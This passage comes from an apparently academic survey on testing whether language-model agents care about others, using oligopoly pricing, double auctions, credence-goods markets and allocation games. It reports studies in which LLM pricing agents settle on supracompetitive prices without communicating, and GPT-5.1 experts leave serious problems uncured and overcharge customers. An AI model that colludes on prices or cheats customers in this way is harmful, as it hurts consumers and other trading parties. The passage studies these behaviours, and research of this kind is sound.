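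The evaluator could also tell the firm that nobody receives the rival's profit. The firm with λ = 1 would then produce 4.5, because its extra output would no longer hurt anyone it cares about. The selfish firm would stay at 3, because the rival could still retaliate.

The evaluator could test for concern about customers by changing what the customers' gains are worth without changing demand. For example, real people could receive the consumers' surplus as money in one version of the game but not in another. When the payments stop, a firm with μ = 0.5 that faces a rival producing 6 cuts its output from 6 to 3, but selfish firms that compete on price have no reason to react.

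| Type of firm | Usual output | Known last round | Rival's profit goes to no one | Consumers' gains go to no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about its rival, λ = 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Selfish, fears retaliation | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully Kantian | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cares about consumers, μ = 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Spiteful, λ = −1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The Kantian firm produces 3 in every column, so the test is clearer when the rival produces more than usual. If the rival produces 5, the Kantian firm still produces 3, while the firm with λ = 1 cuts its output to 1 to keep the rival's price up. A selfish firm that expects no further rounds produces 3.5.

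### High prices from a model trained to be selfish

Language models often charge high prices in games like these. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. The only goal they were given was to maximise long-run profit. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. In their written plans, the agents mentioned a concern about price wars, which fits selfish restraint better than kindness to the rival.

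Lu and colleagues used the same market to compare GPT-4o with two versions of it that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, each on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with worked solutions. For one version the solutions maximised the player's own payoff, and for the other they followed a Kantian preference of degree 0.5.

Each firm in this market has a cost of 1 per unit. Some buyers stay with the more expensive seller, so even selfish firms that ignore the future charge more than cost. Their equilibrium price, the competitive benchmark, is 1.47. The price that maximises the firms' joint profit, the monopoly benchmark, is 1.93.

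Each version played against a copy of itself in three runs of 300 rounds under each of two prompts. One prompt stressed long-run profit. The other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds. It also shows the λ that an evaluator would infer by treating each price as a sign of concern for the rival. If both firms have weight λ and ignore the future, their price p satisfies

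p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − (1 + λ)s)

where s is the share of potential buyers that each firm serves. At a price of 1.726, for example, s is about 0.43 and λ is 0.53.

| Agent | Prompt | Price | Inferred λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Long-run profit | 1.838 | 0.77 |
| Trained to be selfish | Long-run profit | 1.726 | 0.53 |
| Trained to be Kantian | Long-run profit | 1.639 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | Undercutting | 1.528 | 0.13 |
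| Trained to be selfish | Undercutting | 1.475 | 0.01 |
| Trained to be Kantian | Undercutting | 1.436 | −0.10 |

The agent trained to be selfish appears to care a good deal about its rival under the long-run prompt and not at all under the other, although the payoffs were the same. Lu and colleagues observed that under the long-run prompt this agent tended to avoid aggressive price cuts, which preserved its future profits. Preserving those profits explains the higher price even if the agent doesn't care about its rival.

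The Kantian agent's prices are harder to explain. A fully Kantian seller would charge the monopoly price, and one with a Kantian degree of 0.5 should charge about 1.71 even if it ignores the future. The agent charged less than the selfish one under both prompts, and less than the competitive benchmark under the undercutting prompt. Lu and colleagues consider that low price consistent with favouring outcomes that everyone could adopt. This would make sense if the agent also imagined itself as a buyer, but its training examples were prisoner's dilemmas with only two players.

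The training may also have only partly worked. Lu and colleagues fitted their preference formula to the supposedly selfish agent's choices in short games and obtained β = 0.22 and a Kantian degree of 0.17, although both should have been zero. With only three runs per pairing, the smaller price differences could also be due to chance.

When the Kantian agent faced the selfish one under the long-run prompt, it charged 1.683 on average, while the selfish agent charged 1.656 and earned more. Generosity to its rival could explain the Kantian agent's higher price, but so could inertia, since Lu and colleagues found that the Kantian agent often settled on a price and then hardly changed it.

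### Price leaders that earn less than their followers

Lee tested newer models in a market with four firms, using the cheapest version from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit over an unknown number of rounds, without explaining how demand depended on price. Each of 11 combinations of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive benchmark was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

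When all four firms used the same model, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.51 for DeepSeek, 1.91 for Claude, 2.29 for Gemini and 2.62 for GPT. Very different behaviour produced these averages. In 17 of the 20 Claude runs, the firms earned close to monopoly profits. The GPT firms never settled on a price. Their prices drifted far above the monopoly price in 14 runs. In two runs, prices fell below cost, although nothing in the firms' written plans suggested generosity to customers. The plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other firms' prices.

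In four of the Gemini runs, all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Each earned about 0.03 a round, less than half of what it would have earned at the competitive price. Concern for the other firms cannot explain this. If one firm had cut its price to 2.00, its profit would have risen to about 0.49, while the other three would have lost about 0.05 between them. Even a firm with λ = 1 would have cut its price, and customers would have gained too. In their notes, the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. They had not tried enough prices to learn that this was wrong.

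This inertia matters when interpreting the results from mixed markets. In markets with two Gemini firms and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. The Gemini firms earned less, by 28 percent of the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. Across all markets that included Gemini, a Gemini firm that a rival had just undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time after round 30.

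Gemini kept letting rivals take its customers, which could reflect concern for their profits or a reluctance to change prices. It changed its price in only 8 percent of rounds after the first 30. Only the second explanation also fits the fact that it stayed at 3.00 when a cut would have helped almost everyone. Lee's agents did not know when the game would end, so their last-round prices cannot be used to test whether the survivors of the early price cuts were holding back for fear of retaliation.

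### One model, two price levels

How a developer connects a model to a market can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) mostly used one model, Gemini 3 Flash. In their main market, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller and will pay up to 0.36, and each unit costs the seller 0.10. With two selfish sellers that ignore the future, the price should end up between 0.10 and about 0.13.

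In one setup, the model chose a price every round after reading a full record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices. It played a copy of itself in five runs of 300 rounds. Consumers received 15 percent of the gains from trade, which implies an average price of about 0.32. In another setup, the model saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 rounds it assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices, and a program drew each round's price from them. Over ten runs of 2,000 rounds, consumers received 95 percent of the gains, which implies a price of about 0.11.

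An evaluator might infer concern for the rival from the first market alone, or concern for customers from the second alone. The prompts differed too, but that does not explain the result, because prices also ended near cost with the first setup's more profit-oriented prompt and summaries every 50 rounds.

Bichler and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time in the market that Lu and colleagues had used, with five runs for each version. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive benchmark. Reading a summary gives an agent no obvious reason to care less about its rival's profit, but an agent that keeps its price high only while its rival does the same needs to see what the rival charges. This evidence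 favours strategic restraint but does not prove it, because hiding the rival's prices may also make an agent less aware that it has a rival.

The agents' written plans are consistent with this. Agents with the full record often wrote that a profitable price cut might lead the rival to charge less later, and they sometimes gave that as their reason for rejecting the cut. Bichler and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

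In one run, an agent that saw the full record faced an agent that saw only a summary, and each could see the other's prices. Over the last 100 rounds, the first agent always charged 0.36. The second matched that price in two-thirds of the rounds and charged slightly less in the rest, which earned it 66 percent of their combined profit. When they tied, the first agent could have nearly doubled its profit for that round by charging a fraction less, and the second would have lost almost as much as the first gained. A firm that ignored the future would pass up this gain only if its λ were close to 1, but a selfish firm would also pass it up if it expected a price war.

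The first agent was less accommodating in another run, where the second could not see its prices. It repeatedly undercut the second agent to win back customers, then returned to a high price. A firm with λ close to 1 would have had little reason to do so. These are single runs, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Missed trades in a double auction

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Vernon Smith's 1962 double auction with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. In the competitive equilibrium, six units trade at $2.00. (The sixth trade is between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00, so five trades are enough to realise all the gains.)

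Each market lasted five rounds, and each trader could trade once per round. Traders knew their own value or cost but not anyone else's, and were instructed to maximise profit. At each turn, the program randomly picked a trader who had not yet traded that round and let them post an offer. A new offer had to improve on the best one from its own side, and a trade took place as soon as a bid met an ask. A round ended after 300 turns.

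Struski and colleagues ran ten markets for each of three models. The table compares the final round with Smith's results. The fourth column gives the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price variation | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
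| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily towards the equilibrium the way people had. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round because its traders usually improved their offers by one cent and waited for the gap between bid and ask to close almost completely. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best ask is $3.00, closing the gap one cent at a time takes about 200 turns. Many rounds ended while traders who could have gained from trading were still waiting.

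An agent that gives up a profitable trade leaves both itself and the other trader worse off, so its loss isn't a sign of generosity. Suppose a buyer values a unit at $2.75, and a seller with a cost of $1.25 asks $2.10. Accepting gives the buyer $0.65 and the seller $0.85. If the buyer instead bids $1.91 and the seller later accepts, the buyer gets $0.84 and the seller $0.66. A selfish buyer prefers to bid $1.91 if it thinks the chance that the seller will accept is above 77 percent. A buyer with λ = 0.5 needs a chance above 92 percent, because it also gives half weight to the seller's loss if they fail to trade. With λ = 1, it would never risk the trade for a better price. Generous traders should therefore miss fewer trades than selfish ones.

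Hard bargaining or poor judgement of how long a round would last explains the missing trades better than generosity does. A buyer might hold back so that another buyer who values the unit more can have it, but the other buyer would then make the trade, so the total would not fall. The prompt mentioned a limit on orders, but traders who kept missing profitable trades could have learned from earlier rounds to settle sooner. Spite is also possible, since a buyer with λ = −0.5 would wait if its chance of a better price were above 44 percent. An evaluator therefore cannot take missed trades as proof of ordinary selfishness either.

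Some of the models' other behaviour looks more generous but could also be selfish. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically accepted an offer when bid and ask were still about $0.50 apart, giving up a chance of a better price. A selfish trader afraid of missing out would do the same. Words about urgency and securing a trade became more common in the reasoning text that accompanied these decisions, though Struski and colleagues treat this text as only suggestive.

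When GPT-5.4 traders were on the side that opened second, they almost always started at their own limit. A seller with a cost of $1.25, for example, would ask for $1.25, leaving the entire gain to the buyer. Traders on the side that opened first asked for a profit. Concern for the other side should not depend on who goes first, so Struski and colleagues attribute the pattern to anchoring, in which the first offer influences what later traders ask for.

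GPT-5.4 mini also behaved differently as a buyer and as a seller. When its buyers raised the best bid, they did so by more than $0.25 nearly 40 percent of the time, while its sellers lowered the best ask by a single cent over 90 percent of the time. Buyers' values and sellers' costs were mirror images, so the two roles offered the same opportunities. An evaluator who saw only the buyers might conclude that the model was willing to give money away, even though it usually gave up as little as it could when selling.

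## Choosing a market in which selfish and altruistic agents act differently

Schmidt argues that social preferences have no effect on a competitive market if and only if two conditions hold. Traders' preferences must be separable, so that what others have doesn't change how a trader ranks its own bundles of goods. Contracts must also be complete, meaning that they specify everything that matters about the good in every circumstance and a court can enforce them. Both conditions are plausible for rice and oil. To detect an agent's concern for others, an evaluator needs a market in which at least one condition fails.

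### Investments with uncertain returns

Separability tends to fail when traders face uncertainty. In Schmidt's example, a sudden loss hurts a person more if nobody else in the neighbourhood suffers it. The value of an extra pound in a bad year then depends on how the neighbours do that year, so the person's investments depend on the neighbours' investments. Heidhues and Riedel likewise find that agents with social preferences typically don't behave as if they were selfish in uncertain environments.

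Suppose two funds each turn £50 into either £100 or £36, with equal chances and independently of each other. An agent with £50 to invest values a final sum of £w at m = √w. If it puts everything in one fund, its average m is 8. Splitting the money equally raises this to 8.12, because one fund's good result often offsets the other's bad one, so a selfish agent splits its money.

Now suppose a neighbour has put £50 in the first fund, and the agent is inequity-averse with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, comparing its own m with the neighbour's. If the agent splits its money, it has a one in four chance of finishing 2.25 ahead and a one in four chance of finishing 1.75 behind. These gaps lower its average score to 7.70. If it copies the neighbour, there is never a gap and it scores 8, so it puts everything in the first fund. If the neighbour had chosen the second fund, the agent would have chosen that one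 too. Schmidt uses this motive to explain herding in asset markets, where people may hold a poor investment because their friends hold it.

An altruistic agent that maximises its own m plus half of the neighbour's would still split its money, because its choice of fund doesn't affect the neighbour's returns. So an investment market can reveal that an agent compares itself with others, but not that it wants others to do well. An agent may also copy its neighbour because it thinks the neighbour knows more about the funds. An evaluator could rule this out by telling the agent that a coin toss decided where the neighbour's money went.

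### Work that no contract can enforce

Altruism is easier to see when a contract lets the agent decide something important. Schmidt's main example is employment. A contract can fix a worker's wage but can't describe everything the worker ought to do, and no employer can watch all the time. Economists study this with the gift-exchange game, in which a firm offers a fixed wage and a worker who accepts it then chooses how much effort to make. More effort lowers the worker's payoff and raises the firm's. If the two will never meet again, a selfish worker makes the least effort possible.

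A version of Schmidt's model shows how other types behave. Suppose that effort e costs the worker e²/2 and adds 6e to the firm's revenue, which is 12 without any effort. At wage w, the worker earns w − e²/2 and the firm earns 12 + 6e − w. A worker with weight λ on the firm's profit maximises

w − e²/2 + λ(12 + 6e − w)

The best effort is 6λ at any wage. An inequity-averse worker with β = 0.6 instead works until both sides earn the same. At a wage of 6, both earn 6 with no effort, so this worker makes none. At a wage of 13, an effort of 2 leaves both with 11.

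| Type of worker | Effort at a wage of 6 | Effort at a wage of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Altruistic, λ = 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Inequity-averse, β = 0.6 | 0 | 2 |

An evaluator who offered only the low wage would mistake the inequity-averse worker for a selfish one.

Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl ran the first gift-exchange experiment in 1993. Schmidt reports that almost all workers made the minimum effort at low wages, while many worked harder at higher wages and many others made the minimum effort at every wage. This looks like a mixture of selfish and inequity-averse workers, and not much like altruism with a constant λ. It also fits reciprocity, in which a worker returns the firm's kindness. Drawing the wage at random would help to separate inequity aversion from reciprocity, because it creates the same gap in earnings without any kindness from the firm.

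In a 2004 experiment by Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr, the minimum effort was 1 and the efficient effort was 10. Workers who met a firm only once chose an average effort of 3.3. When firms could rehire the same workers over 15 periods, the average rose to 6.9. The 3.3 is better evidence that workers cared about others, because when rehiring is possible, a selfish worker may also work hard to be rehired on good terms.

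Competition for jobs didn't remove this behaviour. There were more workers than jobs, and unemployed workers were eager to accept less, but firms were reluctant to cut wages because workers who accepted the lower offers then shirked. In the markets where several responders competed for a share of a pie, a responder had nothing left to decide after accepting. In the labour market, the worker still chooses how much effort to make after competition has settled who gets the job and at what wage, and this choice can reveal the worker's type.

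Competition can even increase effort. In a 2009 experiment by Björn Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, firms could see a worker's effort in the previous three periods. Average effort was 4.7 when each firm was matched with a single worker, and 7.3 when firms and workers competed for each other. Schmidt attributes the increase to the greater value of a good record, so it isn't evidence that competition made the workers kinder.

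### Experts who know what the customer needs

A car owner with a rattling engine often can't tell whether it needs a new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one. Economists call such services credence goods. The seller knows what the buyer needs and can profit from the buyer's ignorance, so a seller who cares about the buyer has many chances to act differently from one who doesn't.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Each market had four experts and four customers, all played by the model. Each customer was equally likely to have a serious or a minor problem and didn't know which. A cure was worth 10 to the customer. The major treatment cost the expert 6 and cured either problem, while the minor treatment cost 2 and cured only the minor one.

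Each expert posted two prices between 1 and 11, one for each treatment. Customers saw all the prices and either chose an expert or stayed out of the market and earned 1.6. A customer who chose an expert had to accept the treatment and pay for it, even if it failed. An expert without customers earned nothing.

Erlei and Meub compared three legal regimes:

- With no rules, the expert could give either treatment and charge either price.
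- Under verifiability, customers could see which treatment they received, so the expert had to charge the price of that treatment.
- Under liability, the expert had to cure the problem but could still charge either price.

An expert can cheat by leaving a serious problem uncured, by giving the major treatment for a minor problem, or by charging the major price for the minor treatment. Each kind of cheating reveals something different about the expert's preferences, and how much it reveals depends on the rules of the market.

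### What the expert's choices imply about λ

Take an expert with no rules to obey and a customer with a serious problem. The customer has already committed to paying. Whatever price the expert charges, the major treatment costs it 4 more than the minor one and is worth 10 to the customer. The expert cures the problem if

10λ ≥ 4

so honest treatment implies a λ of at least 0.4, if altruism is the reason for it.

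The price charged only moves money between the two sides, so an expert with a λ between 0.4 and 1 cures a serious problem but still charges the major price when it provides only the minor treatment. An evaluator who counted every kind of cheating together would miss this expert's concern for the customer.

Under verifiability, the threshold depends on the posted prices. If the major treatment costs the customer d more than the minor one, curing a serious problem costs the expert 4 − d and improves the customer's payoff by 10 − d. The expert therefore cures it if

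λ ≥ (4 − d)/(10 − d)

This gives a threshold of 0.4 when the two prices are equal and 0.25 when they differ by 2. At prices of 3 and 7, d is 4 and the threshold is zero. The expert earns 1 from either treatment, so a selfish expert has no reason to cheat, and the evaluator learns nothing from honest treatment. Cheating would be more informative, because it would make the customer 6 worse off without earning the expert anything extra, and an expert with a positive λ would do this only by mistake.

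If the price difference d is more than 4, an expert can profit by overtreating minor problems. Overtreating earns the expert an extra d − 4 and costs the customer d, so an expert that refuses has a λ of at least (d − 4)/d. With prices of 3 and 11, for example, refusing implies a λ of at least 0.5.

In theory, competition under verifiability leads selfish experts to charge 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one, and to treat everyone honestly. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, note that experiments with people contradict this. They suggest that sellers differ in their social preferences, and their own experiments support that explanation. Inequity aversion, for example, can lead to overtreatment. When the problem is minor, the expert earns 1 from either treatment, but the customer gains 7 from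 the minor treatment and only 3 from the major one. An expert that dislikes being behind overtreats to narrow the gap, while an altruistic expert doesn't because overtreatment would leave the customer 4 worse off.

Liability forces every type of expert to cure every problem, which makes the contract nearly complete in Schmidt's sense. The expert can still overcharge for a minor problem, but that choice distinguishes a selfish expert only from one that has a λ of at least 1 or dislikes being too far ahead. An expert with λ = 0.5 behaves just like a selfish one.

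With no rules, an evaluator can also distinguish altruism from inequity aversion by looking at treatments and prices together. Suppose the prices are 6 and 8, which split the gains equally if the expert is honest.

| Type of expert | Serious problem | Minor problem |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Minor treatment, charges 8 | Minor treatment, charges 8 |
| Altruistic, λ = 0.5 | Major treatment, charges 8 | Minor treatment, charges 8 |
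| Inequity-averse, α = 0.2 and β = 0.6 | Major treatment, charges 8 | Minor treatment, charges 6 |

Here the evaluator has to set the prices, since an expert that sets its own prices also controls how tempting cheating is. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter fixed prices to distinguish inequality aversion from a preference for efficiency, and then classified human experts by the treatments they provided.

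### How GPT-5.1 treated its customers

Erlei and Meub gave some experts no stated objective. They prompted each of the others to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the customer, or to maximise the total payoff of the two. These prompted experts are induced types, agents whose preferences the experimenter has set in order to check whether a test can detect them.

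Erlei and Meub ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of objective and legal regime, 600 in all. With no rules, customers almost always chose an expert when the experts were maximising the total payoff, and never did in the other three groups. The experts maximising the total payoff posted average prices of about 2 for the minor treatment and 6 for the major one, while those with no stated objective posted about 5 and 8. The other three groups made no sales for an evaluator to study, but Erlei and Meub had also asked every expert in advance how it would treat each of the four customers. The experts with no stated objective and those told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the minor treatment and charge the major price.

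Customers did enter the market when it lasted 16 rounds, mainly because experts lowered their prices. Erlei and Meub ran 15 of these markets for each combination but left out liability. The table shows the markets in which customers couldn't recognise an expert from one round to the next. It compares them with a 2011 experiment in which Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter had people play the same game. Incomes are averages per round.

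| Experts | Serious problems left uncured, no rules | Minor treatments overcharged, no rules | Expert's income, no rules | Customer's income, no rules | Serious problems left uncured, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 2.36 | 1.21 | 53% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 62% | 2.04 | 1.61 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 1.31 | 2.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | −0.01 | 5.55 | 0.2% |
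| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 7% | −0.82 | 6.23 | 3% |

The induced types behaved very differently, so this market can detect concern for customers. Without a stated objective, GPT-5.1 treated customers much as it did when told to maximise its own payoff. Taken at face value, its choices with no rules imply a λ below 0.4, and its choices in the verifiability markets lower this limit to about 0.17. In those markets, the experts without a stated objective that attracted customers posted average prices of 2.73 and 5.49. An expert with a λ above the lower limit would cure serious problems at these prices, but these experts cured none. However, every expert's prompt also told it to find a strategy and plan ahead, which may have encouraged the model to play for its own points.

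People were less uniform, curing 27 percent of serious problems with no rules and 47 percent under verifiability. At the average prices of the human experts who had customers, verifiability lowered the threshold for λ from 0.4 to about 0.22. If λ varies from person to person, a lower threshold should lead more experts to treat honestly, which is consistent with the higher cure rate. The comparison isn't exact, because human experts, unlike the model, earned 1.6 if they stayed out of the market.

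Prices would have been a poor guide to the experts' types. Under verifiability, customers paid an average of 2.70 to experts with no stated objective and 4.27 to those that maximised the total payoff. The cheaper experts left every serious problem uncured. Customers had little effect on this behaviour because they looked mainly for low prices, rather than considering which treatment the prices gave the expert a reason to choose.

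When there were no rules, the experts that maximised the total payoff set prices so low that they lost money. For an agent with λ = 1, it makes no difference which side gets the money, but attracting customers matters because every cure adds to the total. Low prices attract them, although higher prices that still attracted everyone would have produced the same total.

Experts given the fairness prompt didn't behave quite as the formula for inequity aversion describes. With no rules, they gave the major treatment to 26 percent of customers with minor problems. Their average prices were about 4 for the minor treatment and 5 for the major one. At those prices, an expert treating a minor problem would have made the two payoffs most equal by giving the minor treatment and charging 5, which leaves the expert with 3 and the customer with 5. Giving the major treatment at the same price leaves the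 expert with −1 and the customer still with 5. Yet the experts rarely overcharged. The model may have taken "fairness" to mean charging the right price rather than making the payoffs equal, although average prices hide differences between markets.

### Honest experts who follow a principle

An agent may also cure a serious problem on principle when the customer can't check the work. Suppose a lottery decides which of two agents is the expert and which is the customer. A Kantian agent asks what it would earn if the other agent used the same strategy. Always curing serious problems costs it 4 when it is the expert and gains it 10 when it is the customer. An agent with degree of morality k cures the problem if k is at least 0.4. This is the same threshold as for λ, so we can't infer which motive an agent has from a high rate of honest treatment.

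*Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) compares the two motives in a simple bargaining model. A seller names a price while a buyer names the highest price they will accept, and they trade if the seller's price is no higher than the buyer's limit. Each agent chooses both numbers before learning which role it will have.

Suppose a laptop costs the seller £60 and is worth £100 to the buyer. If the seller asks for more than £100 and the buyer will pay no more than £50, there is no sale. Two selfish agents can get stuck there because neither can make a sale happen alone without losing money. Two altruistic agents can get stuck there too if their λ is at most 0.6, the ratio of the laptop's cost to its value. Above 0.6, a seller would rather give the laptop away than keep it, because the buyer's £100 gain matters more to it than its own £60 loss.

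Kantian agents avoid this failure with any degree of morality between 0 and 1. A Kantian agent that asks for £110 but would pay only £50 can see that if the other agent did the same, they would never trade. It gains by asking for a price that it would also pay. In equilibrium, two such agents trade at the same price whichever of them is the seller, while the price between two altruistic agents may depend on which one sells.

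An evaluator can have an agent state both the price it would ask as a seller and the most it would pay as a buyer before assigning the roles at random. An agent whose selling price is higher is not behaving as a Kantian agent would in equilibrium. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because selfish and altruistic agents might also choose £80 in both roles.

Rivero-Wildemauwe also considers sellers who may have a defective item that is worth less to the buyer than to the seller. If good items are common enough, a sufficiently high degree of morality ensures that only good items are sold. Even strong altruism may not ensure this, because an altruistic buyer doesn't much mind overpaying, and the high price then gives an altruistic seller a reason to sell a defective item too.

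The expert market allows a more direct test. The evaluator could keep the lottery that decides who is the expert, but tell the tested agent that the other agent's points will go to no one. Honest treatment then benefits nobody, so an altruistic expert stops curing serious problems. A Kantian expert continues, because it would still want a cure if it were the customer and its own points were at stake. The evaluator could also let the other agent's points benefit someone again and tell the tested agent that it will always be the expert. An altruistic expert then cures the problem, but a Kantian expert that considers only roles it might really have no longer has a reason to.

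| Type of expert | Roles by lottery, customer's points count | Roles by lottery, customer's points go to no one | Always the expert, customer's points count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Doesn't cure | Doesn't cure | Doesn't cure |
| Altruistic, λ = 0.5 | Cures | Doesn't cure | Cures |
| Kantian, k = 0.5 | Cures | Cures | Doesn't cure |
| Follows a fixed rule of honest treatment | Cures | Cures | Cures |

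The last row matters for language models because they may have learned to treat customers honestly without weighing anyone's payoff. Such a model might treat customers honestly even when its role is fixed and nobody receives the customer's points, while the other three types would all cheat under those conditions.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe made a similar comparison in their experiment on selling a defective good, in which 453 people each faced two series of 20 choices. With neutral wording, people chose the selfish option an average of 8.9 times out of 20 when the instructions told them only that they were the one choosing, and 6.5 times when the instructions stressed that they might land in either role. When the wording described a sale, the averages were 11.7 and 8.2.

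The sizes of the gain and the loss determine how strong a Kantian motive must be for someone to give up the gain. A person who doesn't mind being ahead needs a degree of morality of only 0.11 to give up a gain of 10 that would cost the other person 90. Nobody with a purely Kantian motive would give up a gain of 15 that costs the other person 10, because they would still come out ahead if everyone took such gains.

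Describing the game as a sale instead of in neutral terms affected people's choices about as much as the reminder about roles. An evaluator who compares fixed roles with a lottery therefore has to keep the rest of the wording the same, or they could mistake an effect of the wording for a difference in motive.

### A checklist for the evaluator

A market can help to tell an altruistic agent from a selfish one if it meets four requirements.

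- The agent's choice changes what some particular party receives. Buying rice at the market price fails this requirement, and so does choosing an investment fund. In the expert market, a cure is worth 10 to one customer, and the evaluator can check whether the agent responds to that benefit by removing it.
- Helping costs the agent something. Honest treatment at prices of 3 and 7 costs the expert nothing, so even a selfish expert may provide it. The cost also has to suit the λ that the evaluator wants to detect. If a cure cost the expert 1 more instead of 4, honest treatment would reveal a λ of only 0.1.
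- Nothing forces the agent to help. Liability fails this requirement for serious problems. Competition can have the same effect as a law if customers can see what they are getting and leave, so the agent should make the important choice after the customer has committed.
- The agent can't expect a later reward. The evaluator should tell it that the market lasts one round and that no future customer or employer will learn what it did. Otherwise, a selfish agent may be honest for the sake of its reputation.

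## Adding games in which the agent divides money

A market that meets all four requirements is hard to build, and its prices, rules and wording may affect an agent's behaviour as much as any concern for the customer. An evaluator can therefore add a simpler test, such as giving the agent £10 and letting it decide how much someone else gets. No rival can undercut the agent and, in the simplest version, the other party can't respond. Economists use several of these allocation games because different kinds of agent may divide the £10 in the same way.

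### Changing the price of a gift

In the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the division, a selfish agent gives nothing if the game is anonymous and played only once. An altruistic agent with λ below 1 or an inequity-averse agent with β below 0.5 also gives nothing, because the recipient gains only a pound for each pound the agent gives up. Giving nothing therefore rules out only strong concern for the recipient.

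James Andreoni and John Miller addressed this problem in 2002 by changing the price of giving. Suppose an agent has 12 tokens, worth £1 each if it keeps them, and the evaluator varies what each token is worth to the recipient. The table shows how many tokens each type passes on. The efficiency-minded agent cares only about the total payoff, which is equivalent to λ = 1.

| Type | Token worth 50p to the recipient | Worth £1 | Worth £3 |
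|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altruistic, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Efficiency-minded, λ = 1 | 0 | any number | 12 |
| Inequity-averse, α = 0.2 and β = 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Always passes half | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When a token is worth £1 to the agent but £3 to the recipient, the altruist passes every token, because it values the recipient's money at half its own and half of £3 is more than £1. The inequity-averse agent passes fewer tokens than before, because passing three now leaves both sides with £9.

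The last row describes an agent that follows a fixed rule, as a language model might. An agent that maximises ln(own payoff) + ln(other's payoff) would also pass six tokens at every price, so doing this doesn't prove that an agent follows a rule. But if the recipient already had £6 and tokens were worth £1 to both sides, the maximiser would pass only three, while the rule-follower would still pass six.

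### Choosing between two divisions

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin used even simpler games in 2002, in which one player picks between two fixed divisions of money. A few of these choices can separate the main types. The table lists the agent's own payoff first.

| Type | £10 each, or £9 and £20 | £12 and £3, or £7 each | £10 each, or £6 and £16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | £10 each | £12 and £3 | £10 each |
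| Altruistic, λ = 0.5 | £9 and £20 | £12 and £3 | £10 each |
| Efficiency-minded, λ = 1 | £9 and £20 | £12 and £3 | £6 and £16 |
| Inequity-averse, α = 0.2 and β = 0.6 | £10 each | £7 each | £10 each |

The first choice identifies agents that will pay £1 to give the other party £10. The inequity-averse agent refuses because it would fall £11 behind. In the second choice, only the inequity-averse agent takes the equal division, which costs it £5 and gives the other party £4 more. These two choices separate the selfish, efficiency-minded and inequity-averse agents. The third separates moderate altruism from equal concern, because the agent must give up £4 for the other party to gain £6.

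People's choices vary a lot in these games. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) reports that in one of Charness and Rabin's games, 52 percent of subjects chose 400 each over a division with a larger total. In another, the only equal option was a spiteful one, and nobody chose it.

John Horton first gave these games to language models in 2023, using versions of OpenAI's now-obsolete GPT-3. In the 2026 version, Horton and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model play six of the games 100 times each. Without further instructions, Llama usually chose more selfishly, while the other three tended to choose the larger total. None of them closely matched the human subjects.

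Horton and colleagues also told the models to care only about their own payoff, only about the total or only about fairness. The models mostly chose as instructed, so the games can detect these preferences. The exceptions were DeepSeek and Llama, which didn't choose the spiteful option even when told to care only about fairness.

### Finding the point where the agent switches

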